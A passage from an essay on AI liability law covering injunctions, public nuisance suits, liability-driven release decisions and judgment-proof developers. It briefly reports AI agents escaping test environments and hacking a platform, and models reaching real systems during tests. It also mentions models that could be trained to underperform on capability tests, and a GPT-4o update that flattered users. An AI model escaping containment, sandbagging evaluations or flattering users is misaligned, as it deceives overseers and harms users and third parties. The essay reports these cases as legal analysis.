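On 13 April Judge Harold Kahn ordered OpenAI to keep the account locked until a hearing on 6 May about a longer injunction. He also gave it four days to hand the chat logs to her lawyers, according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). He apparently did not order the warnings to the police and other possible victims. OpenAI says it had already suspended the account on 8 April, so the order mainly prevented it from restoring the account again. The chat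 logs were probably more useful to her, since they could show what the man was planning and she had no other way to get them.

OpenAI objected that a ban on using ChatGPT for any purpose would violate the man's freedom of speech. It relied on *Packingham v. North Carolina* (2017), in which the Supreme Court struck down a law that kept registered sex offenders off social media. The law professor Eugene Volokh takes the objection seriously in *Court Orders OpenAI to Cut off (for 3 Weeks) ChatGPT Access* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026). He says that OpenAI may close any account it likes, but a court order to close one is government action. The man was not a party to the case and had no chance to defend himself. Volokh allows that an emergency order might still be justified for someone whom a court has found to be both criminal and seriously ill. The lack of a hearing seems a stronger objection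 than the free-speech claim, and a court could fix it by notifying the man and letting him respond.

The man had already threatened the woman, so this was not really a case of acting before harm, and his threats made further harm easy to predict. She could also identify the man and the account, which few people who fear an AI model can do. Even so, the order came five months after her report to OpenAI.

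Her complaint also seeks a much broader permanent injunction. Among other things, it would make OpenAI stop providing therapy through ChatGPT, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT*. That would affect every user, and a judge would have to distinguish therapy from ordinary sympathy.

### The names "Cameo" and "io"

Trademark owners have obtained orders against OpenAI almost as quickly. Cameo, which sells personalised videos from celebrities, sued in October 2025 because OpenAI had used the name "Cameo" for a feature of its video generator, Sora. Judge Eumi Lee issued a restraining order within a month, and in December she extended it by 45 days to give herself more time to decide (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Temporary Ban on 'Cameo' Branding Extended in IP Suit*, 2025). A preliminary injunction followed on 14 February 2026, covering only the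 name and anything confusingly similar within Sora (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Blocked From Using 'Cameo' Name in Sora Trademark Lawsuit*, 2026). OpenAI has appealed.

The dispute over "io" is a better example of a court acting before harm, because OpenAI had no device on sale. IYO, a maker of wearable devices, sued in June 2025, a month after OpenAI bought the hardware company Io Products for $6.5 billion. Judge Trina Thompson issued a restraining order that month. A working prototype was enough to persuade her that the injury was imminent, and the Ninth Circuit upheld the order in December.

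OpenAI then announced in February 2026 that it was dropping the name. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Barred From Using 'io' Name for Devices in Trademark Suit* (2026), Thompson called it a "red flag" that the promise appeared to last only until January 2027, about a month before OpenAI says it may launch a device. She granted a preliminary injunction in April, ten months after the restraining order. Both she and Judge Kahn turned a voluntary promise by OpenAI into an enforceable one. This is a modest use of an injunction, but it could help hold developers to safety commitments that become inconvenient.

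Trademark law makes these orders unusually easy to get. Since 2020, a federal statute has required judges to presume irreparable harm once a trademark owner shows that it is likely to win. People who fear an injury from AI have no such presumption. It is also easy to check whether a company has stopped using a name, and OpenAI could comply without changing any of its models.

### What an order against a model would need

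Judge Lee was less receptive in *Concord v. Anthropic*, where music publishers asked her to stop Anthropic from training its models on their song lyrics. She refused in March 2025 because the request was too broad and the publishers had not shown irreparable harm. They had already obtained a narrower protection by agreement, under which Anthropic would keep its filters against reproducing lyrics. Other publishers and authors are now seeking orders that could stop Meta and Anthropic from training on copyrighted works, according to Law360's *3 Suits Say Meta, Anthropic Pirating Books In AI 'Arms Race'*. A copyright order could slow training or make it more expensive by restricting the material used, but it would not restrict what the model can do.

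On 12 November 2026, four nonprofits asked a San Francisco court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX from developing or deploying new AI models (Swenson, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, 2026). According to EconoTimes (*California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems*, 2026), the requested order would apply to more capable systems and would also stop AI systems from conducting or directing research into such systems on their own.

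| Case | What the plaintiff wanted the court to stop | First ruling on the request |
|---|---|---|
| *Doe* | One man's use of ChatGPT | Granted in part, 4 days after the complaint |
| "Cameo" | Use of a name | Granted within a month of the complaint |
| "io" | Use of a name | Granted within a month of the complaint |
| Vermont | A software update | Refused on the day of the motion |
| Musk | OpenAI's change into a for-profit company | Refused 7 months after the complaint |
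| *Concord* | Training on song lyrics | Refused 17 months after the complaint |
| Nonprofits | More capable models from five developers | Pending |

The nonprofits rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which allows private plaintiffs to seek an injunction but not damages. They allege that the companies endanger public health and interfere with people's use of property such as computers. They also say the companies' models have forced them to divert resources from other work. This claim matters for standing because in 2023 California's highest court held that an organisation can sue under this law if it spent staff time responding to a threat to its mission. A federal court would be much harder to persuade, because in 2024 the US Supreme Court rejected a similar argument by a group of anti-abortion doctors.

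Much of the nonprofits' evidence concerns past events. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) opens with July 2026, when hundreds of AI agents escaped from their test environments at OpenAI and hacked another company's platform. OpenAI did not notice for days. The nonprofits also quote the companies' leaders, including Dario Amodei's estimate of a roughly 25% chance that the future of AI goes "really, really badly".

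A company cannot easily dismiss its own chief executive's estimate as alarmist. But Amodei's estimate covered the whole future of AI, not just the next model, and a 25% chance is less than likely. The hacking incidents are better evidence for an injunction because they are recent, similar to each other and likely to recur. They support an order about how developers test and contain agents more strongly than they support a ban on new models.

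If a judge were willing to restrict a model, they would have to state clearly what the order forbids. "More capable" in an order could refer to the computing power used in training, to test scores or to a list of dangerous abilities. Computing power is the easiest to check, but better methods can produce a stronger model with the same computing power. Test scores measure the danger more directly, but a developer could train a model to do badly on the tests.

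Money is another obstacle, because a plaintiff who wants a preliminary injunction usually has to post a bond to cover the defendant's losses if the order turns out to be wrong. Doe's lawyers asked the court to waive the bond, since suspending one account costs almost nothing. If a pause cost a developer $10 million a day, a full bond for six months would be about $1.8 billion. Few nonprofits could raise that, but California and its local governments are exempt from posting bonds.

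Somebody would also have to supervise the order. Judges can appoint outside experts, and the Microsoft antitrust case provides a precedent. From 2002, three software specialists with access to Microsoft's source code helped monitor whether it was obeying the judgment. A similar committee could inspect a developer's training runs and test results, though this would be difficult and the committee would need to know what to look for. If the company disobeyed the order, the judge could fine it for contempt of court.

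An injunction binds the companies in the case and those working with them, so it does little if someone else can release the same thing. In 1979 the US government persuaded a federal judge to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. A statute expressly let the government ask for such an order. The government dropped the case about six months later, after a newspaper published similar information. Legislators could pass a similar statute for AI, but an order against one developer's model could also become pointless if a rival published the weights of an equally capable one.

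### What public nuisance adds

A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with a right that belongs to the public, such as the use of a road or river. Courts usually ask whether the interference is substantial and unreasonable, and whether the defendant caused it. Many also ask whether the defendant controlled its source. A government can sue without identifying an individual victim, but a private person can usually sue only over an injury different in kind from everyone else's.

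The main remedy for public nuisance is abatement, which means ending the nuisance and cleaning it up. A court can order the defendant to do the work or to pay into a fund for it. Unlike damages, abatement is meant to prevent future harm.

Sometimes a court will act before any harm occurs. In 1981 the Illinois Supreme Court upheld an order to close a chemical waste site in the village of Wilsonville and dig up the buried waste, although nothing had yet leaked. The majority relied on evidence that serious harm was highly probable. Justice Howard Ryan agreed with the result but thought the test was too strict, and that a court should accept a lower probability when the possible harm is more severe. His approach is close to Posner's formula and would suit a catastrophic risk from AI much better than *Winter* does. But it was one judge's separate opinion, and the villagers could identify a particular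 site with known chemicals in it.

### Florida's suit against OpenAI and Sam Altman

On 1 June 2026 Florida became the first state to bring a public nuisance claim against OpenAI. The *Complaint* (Florida Attorney General's Office, 2026) makes ten claims, which also include unfair trade practices, negligence, defective design and failure to warn. It names OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as a defendant too. Florida alleges that he personally pushed to release GPT-4o without enough safety review.

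Florida alleges that ChatGPT has helped mass shooters, encouraged suicides, addicted minors and weakened users' critical thinking. It defines a public nuisance as "any annoyance to the community or harm to public health", which is so loose that it could cover almost any unpopular product. The nuisance claim also relies on the conduct described in the other nine claims, so it may do more to expand the available remedies than to establish liability.

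Florida wants a court to declare the marketing and distribution of ChatGPT in the state a public nuisance and to award money to abate it. It also seeks damages and civil penalties of up to $10,000 for each wilful violation of its trade practices law. The state says that tens of thousands of Floridians under 13 use ChatGPT. If a court counted one wilful violation for each of 20,000 children, the maximum penalty would be $200 million.

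The injunctions Florida requests are permanent, so they would come only after it had won. One specific request would bar OpenAI from collecting data from children under 13 without notifying their parents and getting their consent. The request to end the nuisance itself is vague. Florida does not say what changes would stop ChatGPT from being a nuisance, and a judge would need to know that before ordering OpenAI to make them. The case was still pending in October, when eight more states sued.

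A 2001 ruling by a Florida appeals court may weaken the state's case. The court rejected Miami-Dade County's nuisance claim against gun makers, partly because they had no control over the guns after selling them. It also saw the suit as an attempt to regulate guns through the judiciary. OpenAI can argue that the state is likewise trying to regulate AI through the courts, but it will struggle to argue that it lacks control over ChatGPT, because it runs the product on its own servers and can change it for every user overnight.

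### Lead paint and opioids

Public nuisance has a mixed record against companies that sell lawful products. Its best-known success concerned lead paint, which can damage children's brains. Starting in 2000, Santa Clara County and other local governments in California sued paint makers, and a trial judge eventually ordered three companies to pay $1.15 billion to remove old paint from homes. In 2017 an appeals court upheld the companies' liability because they had promoted lead paint for use inside homes while knowing it was dangerous. The court limited the remedy to houses built before 1951. The companies settled for $305 million in 2019.

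The case came far too late to influence how the companies made paint, since the United States had banned lead paint for homes in 1978, but it did make them pay to remove a danger that was still there. It was something of an exception, as the highest courts of New Jersey and Rhode Island rejected similar claims.

The theory faced a larger test in lawsuits over opioid painkillers. In 2019 an Oklahoma judge ordered Johnson & Johnson to pay $465 million for its part in the state's addiction crisis. The Oklahoma Supreme Court overturned the award in 2021, holding that nuisance law does not cover making, marketing and selling lawful products. The court said that the company had no control over its drugs after selling them, and that the people they harmed had suffered individual injuries rather than the loss of a shared public right.

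The Ohio Supreme Court reached a similar result in 2024, but for a narrower reason. Two counties had won $650 million from pharmacy chains, and the court held that the state's product liability law had abolished nuisance claims over the sale of products. OpenAI calls ChatGPT a service in San Francisco, but in a state with a law like Ohio's, it would be better off if ChatGPT were a product. Florida's complaint treats ChatGPT as a product, which could undermine a nuisance claim under such a law.

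Despite these defeats, drug makers, distributors and pharmacies agreed to pay more than $50 billion in opioid settlements nationwide. They faced thousands of cases in many courts and could not count on winning them all. An untested nuisance claim can therefore have a large effect on a company even if it might well fail on appeal. That gives companies a reason to be careful, but it also rewards governments for bringing weak claims in large numbers.

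### School districts against social media companies

More than a thousand school districts have sued Meta, TikTok, Snap and YouTube. They say the platforms' addictive designs forced them to spend money on counselling and on dealing with disruption in class. These cases resemble AI cases more closely than the paint or drug cases do, because the companies still control their platforms.

Two judges in California ruled differently on the school districts' claims in 2024. Carolyn Kuhl, who handles the coordinated state cases, dismissed them because the districts' losses came from injuries to students rather than to the districts themselves. Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who handles the federal cases, let most of the negligence and nuisance claims continue. She chose Breathitt County, a rural district in Kentucky, for the first trial and scheduled it for June 2026.

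In March 2026, juries reached verdicts in two related social media cases, neither brought by a school district. A Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded a young woman $6 million. A New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for breaking the state's consumer protection law. Neither jury decided a nuisance claim. New Mexico had brought one, but the court left it for a later phase without a jury, because judges decide abatement.

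The verdicts are encouraging for anyone bringing an ordinary negligence or consumer protection claim against an AI developer. They are much less informative about nuisance claims and, if anything, suggest that a state can obtain a large penalty without extending nuisance law.

### Whether nuisance should reach AI models

Public nuisance suits could fill a gap, because a state can sue over small, widespread losses that arbitration clauses and legal costs keep individual users from taking to court. The state can also ask the court to prevent future harm, and it has less reason than a bereaved family to accept a private settlement.

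Critics usually object that public nuisance has no obvious limit. Cars, alcohol and fast food all harm public health, and judges would have to decide which industries to reorganise. The American Law Institute, whose summaries of the law guide many judges, concluded in 2020 that product liability law is generally better suited to harmful products. Developers could also face conflicting orders. A court in one state might order OpenAI to report more users to the police while a court in another ordered it to protect their privacy.

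The Oklahoma court's point about public rights is harder to answer for chatbots. A conversation that encourages a suicide does terrible harm to one person and a family. Many such harms make a public health problem, but they don't obviously involve a right that the public holds in common. Public nuisance is a better fit for AI agents that break into computers. A network that everyone relies on is more like a road, and an agent that disrupts it interferes with the public directly. The developer controls the agent, at least if it runs on the company's servers, and a court could order better containment without judging any text the model produces. States that want a strong first case would do better with the hacking incidents than with Florida's long list of harms.

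Abatement would still be harder for AI than for lead paint. An inspector can check that the paint has been removed from a house, but nobody can yet check with the same confidence that a model will never encourage a suicide or attack a computer. A judge would probably have to order procedures instead, such as age checks, outside testing before each release and prompt reports of serious incidents. These procedures would be useful even if the tests are imperfect. But testing methods change quickly, so the judge would have to keep revising the order, with help from experts, for as long as the company continued to release models.

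## How expected liability enters the decision to release a model

Judges seldom restrict a model before it hurts anyone, but a developer may restrict its own model because it expects lawsuits. Before a release, the company estimates what the model could cost it in court and changes its plans if the estimate is too high. Liability can therefore affect a release before any accident or court order, but how well this works depends on how accurate the company's estimate is.

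### From legal review to release

Suppose a developer is about to launch an agent that can make payments from a user's bank account. Its lawyers ask who could lose money and what those people could sue for. They read the complaints against other developers, the few rulings and the company's own contracts. Engineers estimate how often the agent will make mistakes, and the lawyers estimate how many of those mistakes would require the company to pay compensation, and how much. Managers then use these estimates to compare ways of releasing the agent.

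| Choice | Profit before liability | Expected harm to others | Profit if the developer pays for all the harm | Profit if it pays for a quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release as planned | $100 million | $60 million | $40 million | $85 million |
| Delay two months for more tests | $80 million | $30 million | $50 million | $72.5 million |
| Make users approve each payment | $85 million | $20 million | $65 million | $80 million |
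| Do not release | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A developer will make users approve each of the agent's payments if it expects to pay for at least 37.5% of the harm. If it expects to pay for less, such as a quarter, it will release the agent as planned.

Competition can also change the decision. If a rival is about to launch an agent that needs no approvals, delay or restriction might each cost the developer another $30 million in lost sales. Approvals would then leave a profit of only $35 million, so the developer would release the agent as planned even if it expected to pay for all the harm.

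### What the prediction needs

A developer's lawyers can estimate its liability only very roughly when they are unsure how the law applies. In October 2026 Anthropic filed an S-1, the document a company must publish before it first sells shares to the public in the United States. *Anthropic IPO filing flags legal risks as Claude advisor offering expands* (Almazora, 2026) reports that Anthropic expects claims for product liability, negligence and failure to warn, but says it is still an open question whether AI systems are products or services. The law on agents is even less settled. According to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Flags 'Significant & Unpredictable' Legal Risk From Autonomous AI Agents*, Anthropic does not know when an agent's action legally binds the person who deployed it. The company also warns that the liability caps in its contracts may not be "enforceable or adequate".

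Liability affects the decision to release a model only if managers also believe that somebody will enforce the law. A user whose AI agent empties their bank account will notice the loss, but may have to take the claim to arbitration. Enforcement by a state attorney general, who can seek a fixed penalty under a statute, is easier to predict.

The people who approve a release should bear some of the cost if it goes wrong. Anthropic's founders will hold a special share with 50.1% of the general shareholder vote and no economic rights, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). They also own ordinary shares, so a huge judgment would cost them money, but outside shareholders, who would lose money too, could not outvote them. This arrangement could help safety as well, because the founders could accept an expensive delay that other shareholders opposed. As a public benefit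 corporation, Anthropic must weigh the interests of people its conduct affects, but under Delaware law only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue to enforce that duty.

Finally, a company's lawyers can estimate the liability for a harm only if someone at the company has imagined it and described it to them. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made it flatter users and endorse their bad ideas. Some testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for excessive flattery, and its other measurements looked good. It began withdrawing the update three days later, after users complained.

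### Why a wrong prediction can last

Feedforward cannot correct a developer's mistaken estimate of risk. In the earlier example, a $20 million precaution cuts the chance of a $1 billion harm from 5% to 2%. If the developer wrongly believes the risk is ten times smaller, and that the precaution would cut it from 0.5% to 0.2%, it expects to save only $3 million and skips the precaution.

If a developer estimates a 0.5% risk of harm from each release when the true risk is 5%, the next few releases will probably not reveal the error. The chance that ten in a row cause no harm is about 60% at a 5% risk and about 95% at a 0.5% risk. Ten releases without harm therefore slightly favor the wrong estimate, and managers may become more confident in it. If the harm is catastrophic, the first clear evidence of the error will come too late to prevent it.

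A developer that overestimates its expected liability can take even longer to discover the error than one that underestimates it. If it withholds a harmless model, it faces no lawsuits over that model, so no court ever finds that the model was safe. The developer may find out only if a rival releases a similar model.

Engineers usually combine feedforward, which acts on predictions, with feedback, which corrects for observed results. A developer deciding whether to release a model can likewise correct its estimate of expected liability by studying near misses and lawsuits against its rivals, which provide information sooner than a verdict in its own case. But this works only for harms frequent enough to produce near misses, and only if companies share information about them.

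### Character.AI and users under 18

When Megan Garcia sued in October 2024, Character Technologies announced new protections for teenagers and a pop-up that pointed users who mentioned self-harm to a crisis line. Two families in Texas sued in December, and within a week the company announced a more restrictive model for teenagers. On 29 October 2025 it said it would bar users under 18 from open-ended chats by 25 November.

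Character Technologies announced the ban five months after the court let most of Garcia's claims proceed, but much else had happened in between. On 11 September the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, demanded information from the company and six others. Five days later, parents testified in the Senate and more families sued. California passed a law on companion chatbots in October. The day before the company announced its ban, two senators introduced a bill that would have barred minors from such chatbots.

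Character Technologies cited news reports and questions from regulators as reasons for the ban. It did not mention the lawsuits, though a defendant has good reason not to. Axios links the ban to the suicides and the parents' testimony. The ban also cost the company fairly little, since its chief executive said that minors made up less than 10% of its users.

Liability probably contributed to the decision. The changes in 2024 are better evidence of its influence, because each followed a complaint within days and regulators were less active then. But newspapers covered each complaint as soon as the families filed it, so nobody can separate the effect of a lawsuit from that of its publicity.

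### OpenAI's safeguards after the *Raine* complaint

On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI published a list of planned safeguards, which led to several changes. On 2 September 2025 the company promised parental controls within a month and said it would send sensitive conversations to models that reason for longer before answering. Two weeks later it announced that it would estimate users' ages and give those who seemed to be minors a more restricted ChatGPT. It released the parental controls on 29 September. On 27 October it announced an updated GPT-5 that gave the response the company wanted in 91% of difficult test conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 77% for the previous version.

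OpenAI had begun some of this work before the complaint. On 4 August it introduced reminders to take breaks and said it was working on ways to detect emotional distress. It also faced pressure from the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who were reviewing its plan to restructure as a for-profit company. On 5 September they wrote to OpenAI about the deaths and said that its safeguards had not worked. Because OpenAI needed their approval, it had reason to respond quickly even if it expected to win every lawsuit.

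In October 2025 Sam Altman said that OpenAI had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" because of mental health concerns, and that this had made it less enjoyable for many other users. He planned to relax the restrictions for adults, who wanted fewer of them. The company expected to keep the protections for teenagers, whose families have the strongest claims. OpenAI may have been weighing liability against sales, or may simply have thought that children need more protection.

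### Grok in Minnesota

xAI's dispute with Minnesota gives cleaner evidence, because the company changed its Grok chatbot for users in one state. The state had banned AI tools that "nudify" people, which means turning an ordinary photograph into a realistic image of the person undressed.

Minnesota enacted its ban on AI nudification on 7 May 2026, with only one legislator voting against it. xAI sued on 27 July, five days before the law took effect. A federal judge refused to issue a restraining order on 31 July and refused a preliminary injunction on 4 September. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office gives these dates in *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026).

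xAI changed Grok between those last two dates. It says it disabled nudification for users in Minnesota, added restrictions specific to the state and blocked or filtered over 10% more of their image-editing requests, according to Ticong (2026), in *Minnesota’s AI ‘Nudification’ Law Already Changed Grok*. The law allows penalties of up to $500,000 per violation, so 100 violations could cost $50 million. xAI's own rules already prohibited nudifying real people everywhere, but those rules carried no such penalty.

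The judge, Donovan Frank, did not decide whether the law violates the First Amendment. He thought a company in real fear of irreparable harm would not have waited almost three months to sue. The changes to Grok also weakened xAI's case, because the company had not shown that it would soon face penalties or lose money and users. xAI appealed the same day.

The change was confined to Minnesota, so the law explains it more easily than the bad publicity about Grok and sexual images, which was nationwide. xAI complied while arguing that the law was invalid, before any court had found a violation. A developer can therefore respond to expected penalties within weeks, much faster than any of the cases over chatbot deaths have moved.

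But the threat came from a new statute with a starting date and a stated maximum penalty. A developer has far less information for estimating its liability under an ordinary negligence claim. The law also concerned a feature that xAI could switch off in one state without much engineering. A developer would find it harder to remove a general ability, such as finding security flaws, from a model that people use for thousands of other tasks.

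### What Anthropic told investors about holding models back

Anthropic says in its S-1 that it may delay, restrict or withhold a model if its tests or monitoring show that the model needs more testing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). The company warns that doing so could hurt its competitive position and its relations with customers.

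Anthropic has already put off pre-training, the longest and most expensive stage of building a model, for more than a month while it improved its defences against theft. Because this delay protected the company's own property as well as the public, it is weak evidence of how Anthropic would treat a risk that fell entirely on others. Almazora reports Anthropic's warning that similar pauses could delay revenue and let competitors pull ahead.

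Anthropic's S-1 also describes the pressure to release models. The company says that its success depends on having the best models, and that their capabilities may advance faster than it can develop and check safety measures (Mills, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, 2026). It lists legal liability as one cost of a severe accident and warns that insurers may be unable to cover one (Nolan, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*, 2026). But the reason it gives for holding a model back is a test result, not an estimate of legal liability.

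Investors can sue a company that hides important risks when it sells them shares, so a long list of warnings is a response to expected liability. Ortutay counts 93 pages of risks in Anthropic's filing and 38 in SpaceX's (*Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, 2026). The warning that a delay *may* happen therefore doesn't commit Anthropic to one. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the filing makes the company sound less willing to pay for safety than it is, and that Anthropic will not slow down unless its rivals do too (*Anthropic Files Its S-1*, 2026).

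Liability could ease this problem if it applied to every developer, because a company that took more care would then lose less ground to its rivals. But a foreign rival that is hard to sue would keep its advantage. Anthropic already has some interest in its rivals' safety. It warns that a serious accident with another developer's model could damage the whole industry's reputation and bring sweeping regulation.

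### When people give liability as the reason

Managers rarely say that they delayed a product because of lawsuits. Noam Shazeer, who helped build Google's early chatbot and then co-founded Character Technologies, explained Google's reluctance to launch such products by saying there was "too much brand risk in large companies to ever launch anything fun". Reputation and liability overlap, since a lawsuit can hurt a company's reputation as well as cost it money, but Shazeer's remark suggests that a well-known company may hold back even where the legal risk is small.

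Some of the clearest documents about liability concern a company's evidence of harm rather than the safety of its products. In October 2025 a judge in Washington, DC found that Meta's lawyers had advised its researchers to "block" or "limit" parts of their work on harm to teenagers to reduce the company's liability. She ruled that Meta could not keep this advice confidential. Meta called the discussions routine and denied that anyone had deleted findings.

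General Motors had similar habits in the years before its ignition switch recall. A 2008 presentation told employees to avoid words such as "defect" in writing. An investigation that GM commissioned in 2014 found that some employees took no notes at important safety meetings because they believed the company's lawyers didn't want any. The investigators could not find a lawyer who had given that instruction. By acting on their own prediction about liability, the employees made it harder for GM to find out what was wrong with its cars.

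### Measured effects in other industries

Nobody has measured how liability affects the safety of AI models. The best evidence comes from industries where the law changed for some people and not for others.

Researchers have studied the effects of liability most in medicine. Daniel Kessler and Mark McClellan (1996) compared elderly heart patients in states that had limited malpractice liability with those in states that had not. They found that the reforms cut hospital spending by 5% to 9%, with no substantial effect on deaths or complications. Michael Frakes and Jonathan Gruber (2019) used a rule that bars active-duty soldiers, but not their families, from suing over treatment in military hospitals. They found that immunity from lawsuits cut spending on hospital care by about 5% and did patients no measurable harm. Both results suggest that some of the care doctors provide for fear of lawsuits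 has little value.

Other studies found that liability protects patients. Zenon Zabinski and Bernard Black (2022) studied five states that capped damages for pain and suffering between 2003 and 2005. Preventable hospital errors gradually became more common there than in states without new caps. Janet Currie and Bentley MacLeod (2008) studied American births from 1989 to 2001 and found that caps on damages led to more complications, while reforms that made each defendant pay only for its own share of the fault led to fewer. The Hand model would predict fewer complications from the second kind of reform, because that reform can make the doctor most at fault pay more of the damages.

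Liability probably doesn't have a large effect on doctors, because few injured patients sue and insurers usually pay when doctors lose. A study of New York hospitals in 1984 found that fewer than 2% of patients injured by negligence filed a claim. AI developers may respond more strongly to liability because they are large companies with their own legal departments, but only for harms where victims sue more often than those patients did.

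Expected liability can drive companies out of a market, as it did with the combined diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough vaccine. The US Supreme Court described the history in *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011). Families filed only nine lawsuits over the vaccine from 1978 to 1981, but more than 200 a year by the mid-1980s. Two of the three American manufacturers stopped selling it, and the third estimated its potential liability at 200 times its annual sales of the vaccine. Congress responded in 1986 with a compensation fund and limits on lawsuits.

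Many of those families believed that the vaccine had caused permanent brain damage. In 2006 researchers tested 14 patients with this diagnosis and found that 11 had a genetic mutation that causes severe epilepsy. The manufacturers responded rationally to the lawsuits they expected, but those lawsuits poorly reflected how dangerous the vaccine was.

American production of small aircraft fell from almost 18,000 in 1978 to fewer than 1,000 in 1993, and Cessna blamed liability when it stopped making piston-engined planes in 1986. High fuel prices and a large stock of used planes also hurt sales. In 1994 Congress barred most lawsuits against manufacturers over parts more than 18 years old, and Cessna returned to the market. Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok (2012) found that a plane became less likely to crash once it passed that age and its maker's liability ended. Pilots and owners apparently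 took more care when they could no longer expect to recover damages from the manufacturer.

A business that gives an AI agent access to its accounts can prevent some accidents itself, much as a pilot can. Placing all the liability on the developer could make the business less careful. This argument does not apply to strangers the agent harms, since they have no control over it.

W. Kip Viscusi and Michael Moore (1993) compared American manufacturers' liability costs with their research spending and new products to see whether liability discourages innovation. At low and moderate costs, more liability went with more innovation, and at the average cost it raised research spending relative to sales by 15%. At very high costs the effect became negative. Companies seem to redesign their products when the threat of liability is moderate and abandon the market when it is extreme. The study compared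 companies with one another instead of tracking them through a sudden change in the law, so other differences between them may explain part of the result.

AI developers probably still face only moderate liability. The largest payment so far, Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement, equals about 9% of the $16.3 billion in revenue the company reported for the first half of 2026. Payments for injuries are not public, but nothing suggests they are close to that size.

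Liability can deter suppliers more easily than manufacturers. After a jaw implant failed in the late 1980s, patients sued DuPont, which had supplied a small amount of the material, and several companies stopped selling plastics to implant makers. Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo (2022) found that patenting of implants then fell by roughly a third relative to other medical devices. Frontier developers could similarly drop small customers if courts accept the component-maker argument from *Garcia*.

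### How expected liability can backfire

A developer worried about lawsuits may avoid tests or written warnings that a plaintiff could later show to a jury. This fear has some basis in an experiment by Viscusi (2000), in which almost 500 people eligible for jury service were no more lenient toward a company that had carefully weighed the cost of a safety measure against the lives it would save. Participants even set larger punitive awards against companies that had put a higher value on those lives, apparently because they used that value as a starting point.

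Failing to test a product can itself be negligent, because American courts have long expected manufacturers to test their products and to know what an expert in their field would know. Federal evidence rules generally stop a plaintiff from using repairs made after an injury to prove fault. OpenAI won the *Walters* case partly because it could show how much work it had done to reduce errors. Test results mostly hurt a company that finds a danger and releases the product anyway. Managers are therefore most tempted to avoid testing when they have already decided to release, which is also when an honest test would be most useful.

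Tests can themselves cause harm. Almazora describes how four Anthropic models reached real computer systems during cybersecurity tests because someone had wrongly left the test environment connected to the internet. Anthropic has since suspended some of its pre-release tests. The suspension makes sense while Anthropic improves containment, but a long one would leave the company knowing less about its next model.

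Developers may also guard first against the harms most likely to lead to lawsuits. Suppose a company is considering two safeguards that cost $10 million each. One would prevent $15 million of harm to teenagers, whose families would have an 80% chance of receiving compensation. The other would prevent $40 million of losses from stolen passwords, but the victims would have only a 10% chance of compensation. The first reduces the company's expected liability by $12 million and the second by $4 million, so the company pays for only the first, even though the second would prevent far more harm.

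The recent changes at Character Technologies and OpenAI fit this pattern, since both companies concentrated on teenagers and suicide. But the threat of lawsuits still leaves people safer, because without liability the company in the example would buy neither safeguard. The threat does harm only if the first safeguard uses up something the second needs, such as the time of a few skilled engineers in the weeks before a release. That could well happen at a frontier developer, where catastrophic misuse and harm to teenagers both need attention before the same deadline.

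The most familiar objection to liability is that companies will withhold useful products. Only people harmed by a chatbot can sue, not those who would have benefited from a withdrawn one, so the developer's lawyers consider only the harms. In a survey published in 2024 of 1,006 students who used the companion chatbot Replika, 3% said it had stopped them from thinking about suicide. These self-reports don't prove that the chatbot helped, but they suggest that barring all minors from such products could deprive some teenagers of a source of support.

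A developer usually has milder options than withdrawing a product, such as limiting the length of conversations, removing a risky feature or bringing in a person when a user seems to be in danger. Competition also makes excessive caution less likely for a frontier model than it was for vaccines, because a developer that held its model back would lose customers to rivals that release theirs. Excessive caution is more likely for products that earn little and attract many lawsuits, as a chatbot for teenagers may.

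## Harms larger than a developer can pay for

A developer's expected liability stops growing once the damages exceed what it can pay. A company with $50 billion to lose would go bankrupt over a $60 billion judgment or a $1 trillion one, so liability gives it no more reason to prevent the larger harm than the smaller one. Economists call such a company judgment-proof, a term that covers very rich companies facing a large enough catastrophe as well as defendants with little money.

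### Shavell's model with a limit on payment

Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, added this limit to his model of care. If the company has *A* to lose, then under strict liability it expects to pay

*p*(*x*) × min(*H*, *A*)

where min(*H*, *A*) is the smaller of the harm and the company's assets.

Suppose a precaution costs $1 billion and halves a 1% chance of a $1 trillion harm. Expected harm falls from $10 billion to $5 billion, so the precaution is worth $5 billion to society. A developer with $50 billion to lose expects to pay $0.5 billion without the precaution and $0.25 billion with it. It would spend $1 billion to save $0.25 billion, so it declines.

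| What the developer has to lose | Saving from the precaution, strict liability | Saving from the precaution, negligence |
|---|---|---|
| $50 billion | $0.25 billion | $0.5 billion |
| $150 billion | $0.75 billion | $1.5 billion |
| $250 billion | $1.25 billion | $2.5 billion |
| $1 trillion | $5 billion | $10 billion |

As with harms that go unpaid, taking the precaution saves a developer more under negligence than under strict liability, unless courts make a careless developer pay only for the harm that the precaution would have prevented. In this example, a developer under strict liability has a financial reason to take the precaution only if it has more than $200 billion to lose, while under negligence the threshold is $100 billion.

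A judgment-proof company also does too much of a risky activity. Shavell's example is an electric utility with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions of dollars of damage. Similarly, a developer with $50 billion would go ahead with a release that earned $3 billion and carried $10 billion of expected harm, because it would expect to pay only $0.5 billion in damages.

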